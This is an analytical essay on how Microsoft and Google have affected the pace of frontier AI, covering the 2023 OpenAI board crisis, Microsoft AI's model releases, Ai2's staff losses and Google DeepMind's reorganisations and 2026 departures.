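Some people who thought AI was advancing dangerously fast hoped that Microsoft would slow OpenAI's researchers down. LessWrong, an online forum where many contributors worry about catastrophic risks from AI, hosted a debate on this during the crisis. In *Dialogue on the Claim*, one participant argued that Altman's dismissal had probably made the world safer. They expected the people keenest to race towards AGI to go to Microsoft, where bureaucracy would make them far less productive, and OpenAI to close or turn to safety research. Either way, the leading lab would have dropped out of the race. The participant was unimpressed by Nadella's mention of LinkedIn, which they thought had peaked just before Microsoft bought it.

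The other participant expected GPT models to appear at least as quickly as before. Microsoft was rich, and it needed Altman, so it would not risk slowing his group with bureaucracy. At OpenAI, the drive for speed had met some resistance from people such as Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its research on controlling highly capable AI. Their views would have less influence at Microsoft, where profit would matter more. Google might also feel more threatened by a strong AI group inside Microsoft than by a separate company, and speed up its own AI development in response.

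Both participants in the dialogue agreed that they differed mainly over how productive the former OpenAI staff would be at Microsoft. Thirty-six hours later, someone added a note saying that the model had quickly become less relevant. By then Altman was returning to OpenAI. His return disproved the prediction that OpenAI would fall out of the race, but it is not evidence about whether Microsoft's bureaucracy would have slowed his team, because the team never went there.

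The second participant's worry about restraint was also about who would be in control. OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to investors, could dismiss the chief executive, whereas at Microsoft Altman would have reported to Nadella, whose duty was to shareholders. Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI and its risks, mostly kept to the facts in his post of 20 November, though he thought the board had badly botched the dismissal. He noted that people concerned about AI threatening humanity's survival had pointed out that OpenAI's structure was designed for exactly this kind of situation. One of his readers was more pessimistic, writing that if a nonprofit lab ever did restrain development, a very large company would offer its staff whatever it took to hire them away.

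The board's choice of Shear made a slowdown a more concrete possibility. He had said in September that if the current speed of AI development was ten and a pause was zero, the world should aim for one or two. He put the probability of an AI catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent. But he also said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, so it is uncertain how far he would have slowed the company. If most of its staff had left, OpenAI might have had little development left to slow.

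*Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, an Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, raised the possibility that Altman's removal would shift development out of OpenAI without slowing it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in the report that the tools would then come from Microsoft.

In their letter, the employees accused the board of telling OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to this effect, after the executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. A nonprofit that exists to make AGI safe can reasonably prefer having no company to having one that makes AGI dangerous. But closing the company serves that purpose only if the work stops, slows down or passes to more careful people.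 If most of the staff had continued the same work at Microsoft, the directors would have given up control of it, perhaps without making AGI any safer.

### What a threat that nobody carried out can show

Because the staff stayed at OpenAI, the Microsoft unit produced no model whose release date or scores could be compared with OpenAI's. The estimates of four to six months and of more than a year are forecasts that analysts made over a weekend. Later events have not tested them, because the frontier lab that Microsoft began to build in 2024 had different people and a different starting point, and OpenAI's later progress shows how the team did without the move.

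The letter is also weak evidence of how many people would have moved to Microsoft. More than nine in ten employees signed it, but they risked little by signing, and each new signature made it less likely that anybody would have to leave. Some may have wanted Altman back without wanting to work for Microsoft. The early resignations are better evidence. Brockman, Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, another senior researcher, quit before Nadella had announced anything. They were among the people the new unit most needed, and Brockman confirmed that he would join it. A small core would probably have moved, but nobody knows whether the total would have been fifty people or five hundred.

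Despite the later talk of bluffing, employees who signed the staff letter as a tactic might still have gone to Microsoft if the directors had held out. They would have faced a different choice from the one they described in December, because their shares might have been worthless and their colleagues would have been leaving. Microsoft had made the only public offer to hire all of them together, under the leaders they had asked for.

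The episode provides much better evidence about bargaining power. Luciano-Adams reported that Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the employees' threat to leave together far more credible. Nadella testified that hiring the team was not his preference, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. His offer thus helped keep OpenAI's researchers together in an independent lab, where they probably worked faster than they would have under Shear. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board, so the offer weakened the nonprofit's check on the company even though the staff never changed employers.

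## Microsoft's attempt to build its own frontier lab since 2024

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection AI, would run a new division called Microsoft AI. Inflection's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and most of the start-up's roughly 70 employees joined him. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition authority later reviewed the deal.

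Inflection was about a year behind the frontier. Earlier that month it had released Inflection-2.5, which in the company's own tests came close to the year-old GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. The start-up had raised $1.3 billion the previous summer, but its chatbot, Pi, was free, and keeping up would have taken much more money. After the deal it switched to selling AI to businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, said in late 2024 that it would no longer compete to train the largest models. The field lost a competitor, though Inflection might have run out of money anyway.

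The people who moved took 17 months to release a language model at Microsoft, MAI-1-preview, which systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* dates to 28 August 2025. It ranked 13th for text when it entered LMArena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Moving to a far richer employer had not obviously brought the team closer to the frontier. But Suleyman's division also ran the consumer versions of Copilot, so building models was only part of its job.

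### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also limited what Microsoft AI could build at first. Suleyman said in November 2025 that the agreement had until recently barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computation it could use to train a model. The two companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025 that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A cap still applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so, but the companies said it was well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

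Nine days later, Suleyman announced a Superintelligence team to build advanced AI that would stay under human control. By March 2026, GeekWire reported, Microsoft had hired researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Suleyman had given up responsibility for Copilot to focus on models. In October, Microsoft still owned a large stake in OpenAI, sold OpenAI's models to cloud customers and used them in Copilot. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* therefore overstated the break that summer when it described Microsoft as "out of its OpenAI contract".

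### What the new lab has produced

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first large reasoning model, on 2 June 2026. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on any one piece of text, because it has a mixture-of-experts design. Many of its layers contain 512 small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only eight of them.

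Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the team made its design choices. The team trained a "ladder" of increasingly large models, starting at 365 million active parameters, and adopted a change only with evidence from several sizes, because many improvements fade as models grow. One experiment compared the team's design, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, with two versions that had experts in every layer. All three needed similar amounts of computation to reach the same quality, but the versions with experts in every layer took 22 to 37 percent longer because they used the chips less efficiently.

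The team also chose a slower approach by not using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and by keeping AI-generated text out of pretraining as far as it could. Microsoft AI accepted that distillation gets results faster but argued that it makes models harder to steer and improve further. Some of the wait for MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore due to the team's own research decision rather than Microsoft's contract with OpenAI or its bureaucracy.

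By Microsoft's own account, MAI-Thinking-1 was a good medium-sized model. It scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. The technical report ranks it only among "models of similar size". Suleyman said in Microsoft AI's launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, that people in blind comparisons preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model.

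Microsoft AI (2026) announced a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, pretraining took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, twice as many as its predecessor used. Engineers had raised the expert layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24 to 35 percent, which made it practical to have experts in every layer. Microsoft measured the new model as 6.3 to 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1, the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1.

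| Result | Date | Months since Suleyman's hiring | Months since the new OpenAI terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | 28 August 2025 | 17 | – |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2 June 2026 | 26 | 7 |
| MAI-Base-2 (base model only) | 15 October 2026 | 31 | 12 |
| MAI Code 2 | 17 November 2026 | 32 | 13 |

*Time from the first hires, and from the loosening of the contract, to each of Microsoft's main language models, in rounded months.*

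### How close MAI-Base-2 is to the frontier

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the training compute. Business Insider reported the meeting, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed its account in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). If Suleyman's ratio is right, training OpenAI's model would have taken about five months on Microsoft's 16,000 chips. But Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using confidential information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

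Suleyman publicly gave a figure for MAI-Base-2 on 22 November, after OpenAI proposed that labs report their models' perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MAI-Base-2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so Microsoft's model improved on GPT-4 by slightly more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. Suleyman now described MAI-Base-2 as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a weaker claim than the one he had made to staff, though the two statements may rest on different tests.

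Even a clear win in pretraining would not have put a Microsoft product at the frontier. As Microsoft AI explained in June, pretraining does not settle how a model should behave, how it should carry out long tasks or how much computation it should use on an answer. Models learn these things in later training, where labs differ in their practice problems, methods and available compute. Two equally good base models can therefore lead to customer products of very different quality.

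OpenAI also kept releasing new models while Microsoft was developing its own. It introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*), so the base model of GPT-5.6 had been in a finished product for more than three months when Microsoft announced a rival to it. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra.

The claim about compute is more impressive, but some of the saving probably comes from training later, when a lab can skip experiments others have already run. Microsoft had an unusual advantage here because it held rights to some of OpenAI's research as well as its models. The researchers it hired may therefore deserve less credit than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

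Microsoft also compared its model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a Chinese base model with downloadable weights. Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft's model needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less compute, depending on the test. Suleyman told staff that it needed a twelfth of the compute, which is the top of that range. A month earlier, the start-up Magic had reported matching the same DeepSeek model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly half a million dollars. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes smaller training runs than Microsoft's, and each company used its own tests, so their ratios are not directly comparable. Still, large gains in efficiency evidently did not require an incumbent's resources.

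At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft announced seven more models, including MAI Code 2 for programming. Aleinikov's *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model delivers 96 percent of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the cost, but also points to a "cliff" in its results on SWE-Atlas, another coding test. Smith's *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (2026) interprets the launch as a bet that software teams want cheap models for particular jobs more than they want frontier models. Suleyman made a similar point to Reuters, saying that specialised models let Microsoft catch up while spending less, according to 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026).

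Independent rankings show little sign that Microsoft has caught up in general ability. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, no Microsoft model led any of the nine tests, although a Meta model led one. MAI Code 2 did not appear until three weeks later, and a base model on its own could not have competed. Microsoft does better in narrower fields. According to a Microsoft announcement cited by IntuitionLabs, its image generator MAI-Image-2.6 entered the Arena rankings in second place.

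Microsoft's experience with Excel also supports the argument that a large firm's users help it improve its models. According to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, feedback from Excel users brought a small in-house model level with GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. The model also runs on older chips. The comparison with GPT-5.6 is Microsoft's own, and a spreadsheet assistant that costs less to run does not advance frontier AI.

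### Contract limits, chips and culture as causes of delay

The dates in the table seem to suggest that the contract was the main cause of delay. In the 19 months before the new terms, Microsoft AI released one general language model, which ranked 13th. In the 13 months after, it produced MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Base-2 and MAI Code 2. Microsoft was presumably no less bureaucratic in 2026 than in 2025, so bureaucracy alone does not explain the change.

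But the contract clearly did not forbid large language models altogether, since Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview under it. Nor is it obvious that the cap on computation ruled out something better. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. MAI-Base-1 read 33.55 trillion tokens, so

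6 × (35 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The cap would have stopped Microsoft from training a model of this size in 2024 only if it had been set that far below GPT-4. IntuitionLabs gives July 2025 as the cut-off date for MAI-Base-1's training data, so Microsoft also seems to have begun preparing that model before the terms changed.

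The contract probably did more harm through incentives. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's best models, so a second-best model of its own was worth little, and a researcher who wanted to work at the frontier had little reason to join a lab that could not legally reach it. The partnership also made it sensible for Microsoft to divert scarce compute from its own AI teams to OpenAI, as Nadella testified it had done. The new terms arrived together with better chips, new recruits and a decision to spend more, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

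The best evidence that culture slowed Microsoft is that Suleyman split his attention between models and Copilot for his first two years. That is a real drawback of putting a research team inside a product company, and it ended only in March 2026. MAI-Thinking-1 came out less than three months later, so most of the work on it must have happened under the old arrangement. Together, the contract and Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI account for more of the slow start than culture does. They are a weaker excuse for the year since October 2025, when Microsoft went from a mid-sized model to a base model close to one that OpenAI was already selling. That is quick progress for the firm, though it started far behind.

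### What Ai2 lost and what others can still build on

Some of Microsoft's 2026 recruits came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit with about 200 staff. Its main language models are called OLMo. Most companies that call their models open publish only the weights, but Ai2 also releases the training data, code and evaluation tools. Outside researchers can therefore trace a model's behaviour back to the text it learned from, or change one step and retrain it.

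Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left in March 2026 and joined Microsoft later that month. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led the Molmo models for images and text, went with them. GeekWire later named six more, bringing the total to at least ten, including the core of the OLMo team. Ten people are only 5 percent of Ai2's staff, but OLMo depended heavily on a few of them. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Farhadi was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team by late August.

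They had good reasons to leave Ai2. Bill Hilf, who chairs its board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 38-day training run for MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $44 million. Ai2's largest model-building project, which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia support, has $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. One such run would use up almost a year and a half of that budget, not counting the experiments leading up to it.

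Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, is a foundation created under the instructions of the late Paul Allen. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was also replacing its annual grants with funding for individual proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said it was still developing its strategies. If the sources are right, some of the OLMo team might have left without an offer from Microsoft, and those who stayed might have had less money for large models.

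Much of Ai2's work continued after Farhadi left. Its 2026 programmes were already fully funded, and Hilf said that OLMo would continue. Noah Smith, who leads the $152 million project, stayed, and the project brought a new computing cluster online that spring. Ai2 also remained in an alliance of cancer centres that use AI. Everything it had already published stayed available, a total of more than 300 models and other releases with over 33 million downloads by Farhadi's count.

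Microsoft has only partly made up for the likely loss of future open models. Its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 is more than 100 pages long and includes results that many labs would keep secret, such as the comparison of expert layers. Another lab can copy those design choices but cannot repeat the training, because Microsoft built the data set in-house, partly from licensed material. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington, so they may still publish some work openly.

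The move will hardly affect the leading labs, since OLMo was well behind their own models. University researchers and small companies have more to lose, because they relied on Ai2 for complete training recipes that they could afford to study. The move may even have slightly helped frontier development, because Farhadi had wanted to work on the largest models, which Ai2 could not pay for. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the recruits were working on the Superintelligence team's core mission and on post-training, which MAI-Base-2 had not yet gone through when Microsoft announced it.

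## Google and DeepMind from acquisition to the departures of 2026

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up founded to build AGI, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. SemiAnalysis calls the deal the original AI acquihire, and no other deal has kept a frontier research team inside an incumbent for as long. Microsoft's lab is less than three years old and spent much of that time under a restrictive contract. Google has owned DeepMind for almost thirteen years and has tried two opposite arrangements, first leaving the lab largely alone and then merging it with its own AI researchers.

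### Two labs in one company

Google already had an AI lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean, Quoc Le and others had started in California in 2011. DeepMind stayed in London with its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its own research programme, though it later failed to win the legal autonomy it wanted. 肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, argues that Google tolerated DeepMind's independence because it could not have built such a lab itself. Hassabis could persuade leading scientists to spend years on projects with no obvious commercial return.

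This worked very well in science. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Hassabis put John Jumper in charge of AlphaFold, a project to predict the shapes of proteins, six months after Jumper finished his doctorate. The two shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. A start-up could not have offered Jumper that much time, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌病了* (2026), an essay otherwise very critical of Google.

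Keeping the labs apart also wasted compute. In March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that most large language models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. For a fixed amount of compute, a smaller model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter would do better. A week later, Google's researchers in California presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, fewer than 1.5 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model about a quarter of that size on nearly four times as much text. PaLM's training must have begun before DeepMind published, but if the two groups had been one lab, the PaLM team would probably have learned of the result while still planning the run.

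On the other hand, having two labs somewhat reduced Google's risk of backing the wrong idea. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, often at games. Google researchers in California, including Noam Shazeer, invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. If Google had merged the labs in 2014 under DeepMind's priorities, fewer people might have been free to work on the transformer.

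By concentrating talent at Google, the purchase also gave other people a reason to start OpenAI, an independent lab that later overtook Google. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December.

### Chatbots that stayed inside Google

Shazeer had worked at Google since 2000. He left in 2021 after the company decided not to pursue a chatbot he had championed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. 虎嗅网 identifies the chatbot as Meena. SemiAnalysis writes that DeepMind also had a chatbot a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Google held it back for fear of disrupting its core business.

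If that is right, it is a clear example of the replacement effect. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements. But Google also had a reputation for accuracy to protect, and early chatbots often made things up. A February 2023 advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. OpenAI risked much less by releasing a flawed product. Under either explanation, Google was slow because it had a large business to lose.

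The field probably lost less time than Google did, because OpenAI had built its GPT models on the published transformer. Google's researchers now share less. In 2025, DeepMind introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers (first reported by the Financial Times and recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Other labs therefore benefit less from the talent concentrated at Google than they did in 2017.

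### From the merger to the lead of November 2025

The success of ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red", and in April 2023 it merged the two labs into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Gardizy and Efrati reported in *Google's Cloud Unit Gains Key AI Chip Team to Compete With Microsoft* that the merger was meant to speed up Google's AI work. They also reported that, around the same time, Google had moved its AI chip engineers into its cloud business, which would later compete with DeepMind for those chips.

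Google DeepMind announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. That was faster than the 17 months Suleyman's team at Microsoft needed to release a language model, but Google's two labs already had large models, chips and code to build on. Google reported that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, beat GPT-4 by 90.0 percent to 86.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but the two models had been prompted differently. When both saw five worked examples first, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4. Google released Ultra to the public in February 2024, so it had roughly caught up with GPT-4 eleven months after that model's release.

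In August 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, the start-up Shazeer had founded, and to rehire him with some of his researchers. He became co-lead of Gemini with Dean and Oriol Vinyals. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* notes that he is credited as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT.

Gemini 3 then overtook its rivals in November 2025, 31 months after the merger, and this time Altman declared a code red. Early in 2026, Hassabis told Fortune that it had taken a year to eighteen months to work out how DeepMind could serve as the "engine room" for all of Google. This fits the view that the merger worked but needed about two years. But Shazeer had also returned fifteen months before Gemini 3, Google was spending far more on data centres, and co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to help.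 Two separate labs might also have improved a great deal with the same money and the same fear of OpenAI.

### How Gemini fell behind again

Short leads are normal, but it is harder to explain how far Google then fell. In May 2026, it promised its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Google delayed the model after internal tests showed that it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. In August, SemiAnalysis reported that Google had quietly cancelled the model, but a Google spokesperson said it was still in testing. On 4 September, Google ranked seventh on Artificial Analysis's index.

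The spokesperson was replying to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One DeepMind engineer interviewed for the article traced the trouble to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Rivals were already working hard on coding and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. By the time Google noticed, the engineer said, months had passed and the matter had become political. Cai's sources blamed the lack of resources for coding on limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. They also said bureaucracy slowed Google's model releases. Google declined to comment on these claims.

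If the engineer is right, Google had begun to neglect coding before Gemini 3 took the lead. A company can thus reach its highest rank several months after making the decisions that will lower it. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer led Gemini throughout, including when it reached first place and when it failed to prepare for the next stage of competition.

肖 offers a further explanation based on how Google divides its products. Businesses that use coding agents deal mainly with Google Cloud, which sees where the agents fail. DeepMind builds the models and developer tools but struggles to get this information quickly. At Anthropic and OpenAI, feedback from business customers reaches the model teams more directly. This weakens the argument that an incumbent's users speed up its research. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August, but an audience for chat and search is little help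 in finding out why an agent fails in a company's codebase.

### Competition for Google's chips

Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), and designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Yet Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that the company's AI researchers had to wait in line for computing power. Citing The Information, 肖 writes that in December 2025 Google set up a committee to divide its chips, made up of its finance chief and the heads of cloud, DeepMind, and search and advertising. DeepMind also told researchers to spend most of their time on one main project, which received a fixed allocation of computing power. A team that ran out might borrow from another and return the favour later, for example by helping with debugging.

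Meanwhile, Google was supplying chips to Gemini's competitors. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google would sell Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the hundreds of thousands Anthropic already rented from it. SemiAnalysis also put Gemini's annual revenue at $12 billion in mid-2026 and expected Google's sales of AI computing and chips to outsiders to reach about $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. Tech Brew cites a CNBC report that researchers were frustrated because these deals limited their own projects.

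Google can do well from this even if Gemini does not, and it also has a large stake in Anthropic (Business Insider, 2026). Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could succeed in AI without being at the frontier. An incumbent may therefore not always give its researchers the chips it can afford. This need not slow the field, because the chips went to a lab whose models were ahead of Google's, and an incumbent can speed up frontier AI by selling compute even while its own team falls behind.

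### The people who left in 2026

| Announced or reported | Who | Work at Google | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Noam Shazeer | Co-lead of Gemini | OpenAI |
| 19 June | John Jumper | Led AlphaFold | Anthropic |
| 24 June | Jonas Adler | AlphaFold, Gemini and AI coding | Anthropic |
| 24 June | Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold and the training of Gemini | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Jeff Dean | Chief scientist and co-lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop |
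| 5 August | Oriol Vinyals | Co-lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop |
| 5 August | Quoc Le | Co-founder of Google Brain | Discovery Loop |
| 5 August | Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior engineer behind Google's early infrastructure | Discovery Loop |

*The best-known departures from Google's AI work in the summer of 2026.*

Shortly before Shazeer announced his departure, Google moved computing resources from one of his projects to a DeepMind team, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 虎嗅网. People familiar with the change said Google wanted to encourage teamwork and bring its pretraining work together. 虎嗅网 sees this as a sign that the two old labs never truly merged, and says their code, data and working habits remained partly separate.

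But combining parallel projects is also how a merger is supposed to save compute. A researcher whose project loses its chips may then look for an employer who will support it, so the firm can lose researchers by cutting duplicated work. It is unclear whether that happened here. In a public statement quoted in Moyo (2026), *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer called leaving a difficult decision and praised the team at Google, but gave no reason for his departure.

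Jumper was the most famous scientist to leave, but Adler and Pritzel may have mattered more to Gemini. According to 智东西's *曝谷歌再失两员大将，Gemini核心AI研究员要跳槽Anthropic* (2026), Adler had worked on Gemini 1.5, 2.5 and 3 and on the coding effort, where Google most needed to improve. Pritzel had been at DeepMind for almost twelve years and worked mainly on how it trained its models.

Dean's group left on friendlier terms. Their start-up, Discovery Loop, aims to use AI to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis published their memos to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In his memo, Pichai said that Google would be a founding investor in the company and supply it with cloud computing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that the start-up had no employees or office at that point.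 Pichai named only Dean and Ghemawat, but the company's website listed all four founders. Google thus kept a financial interest in their research but lost both of Gemini's technical co-leads on the same day.

### Whether commercial control drove them out

Many people at DeepMind disliked what the lab had become. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In the year to July 2026, DeepMind reassigned most of AlphaFold 2's authors, some of them to Gemini, and 13 of the 29 have now left. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April contract that lets the US military use Gemini.

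The destinations suggest other motives. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August, 60 percent joined Anthropic (25 percent), Meta (21 percent) or OpenAI (14 percent), which were racing to sell similar models. People who mainly wanted to escape commercial work would be unlikely to have chosen them. Staff told Nolan about large offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, exhaustion from 60-hour weeks, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also stresses those shares, which could rise in value more than stock in a listed company. Commercial control is a better explanation for people who left to start research companies, such as David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo.

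Start-ups also lose leaders. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

The broadest figures come from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. According to Nolan, Zeki found that in the second quarter of 2023, just after the merger, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, Meta had 3 hires per departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

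Part of the decline in DeepMind's ratio reflects the growth of its research and engineering staff by about 27 percent a year, enough to more than double it over the period. If DeepMind had kept hiring the same number of people and each employee had been as likely to leave as before, the ratio would still have dropped from 12 to about 5.5. The merger could explain the rest of the fall, but so could the bidding war for these researchers that ChatGPT set off at almost the same time.

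Zeki also described a net loss in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, because 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners specialised in them. But with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. If the departures slowed Gemini down, it was because of who left. Axios makes this case, noting that the most sought-after researchers know which ideas to pursue, have run enormous experiments and can attract other scientists.

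### The August reorganisation

On 5 August, the day Dean's group announced its start-up, Hassabis handed the daily management of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took the title of senior vice president, not chief executive, and reports to Pichai. Google told Axios that the change and Dean's departure were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

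At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to Google proper, Cai reported. Some engineers saw the changes as another step in Google's absorption of the lab and in a shift of power from London to California, where Kavukcuoglu had moved in 2025. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

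The management of Gemini changed much less than the titles did. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis had passed most of that work to deputies soon after starting Gemini in 2023, and wrote in August that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". The biggest effect on speed could come from chips. Senior managers in Google Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their quarrel with DeepMind over TPUs, though it's not clear which side would give way.

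Researchers at Google DeepMind may have less freedom to explore. Some of the leaders who left had protected staff whose research was unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. Pichai also told investors that the plan for Gemini 4 included releasing models almost monthly. 肖 warns that this schedule will reward small gains on known tests and leave less room for the kind of research that once produced DeepMind's breakthroughs.

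### Rival explanations for the October recovery

Less than three months after the reorganisation, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. It scored nine points higher than Google's best model of a few days earlier, though only selected users had access to it. Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher still on 18 November but ranked third, because Anthropic and OpenAI had also released new models. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and it matched Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent. Google had therefore fixed the weakness its engineers complained about in August and was no longer slow to release models.

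Google recovered without eight of its best-known people, but the dates do not support the conclusion that compute and organisation matter more than star researchers. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the reorganisation, and Hassabis's memo of 5 August mentioned progress on it. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's co-leads until that day, and Shazeer had left only seven weeks earlier. They probably helped to choose Gemini 4's design and decide which experiments to run for it, so some of the credit for Carbon's success is likely theirs.

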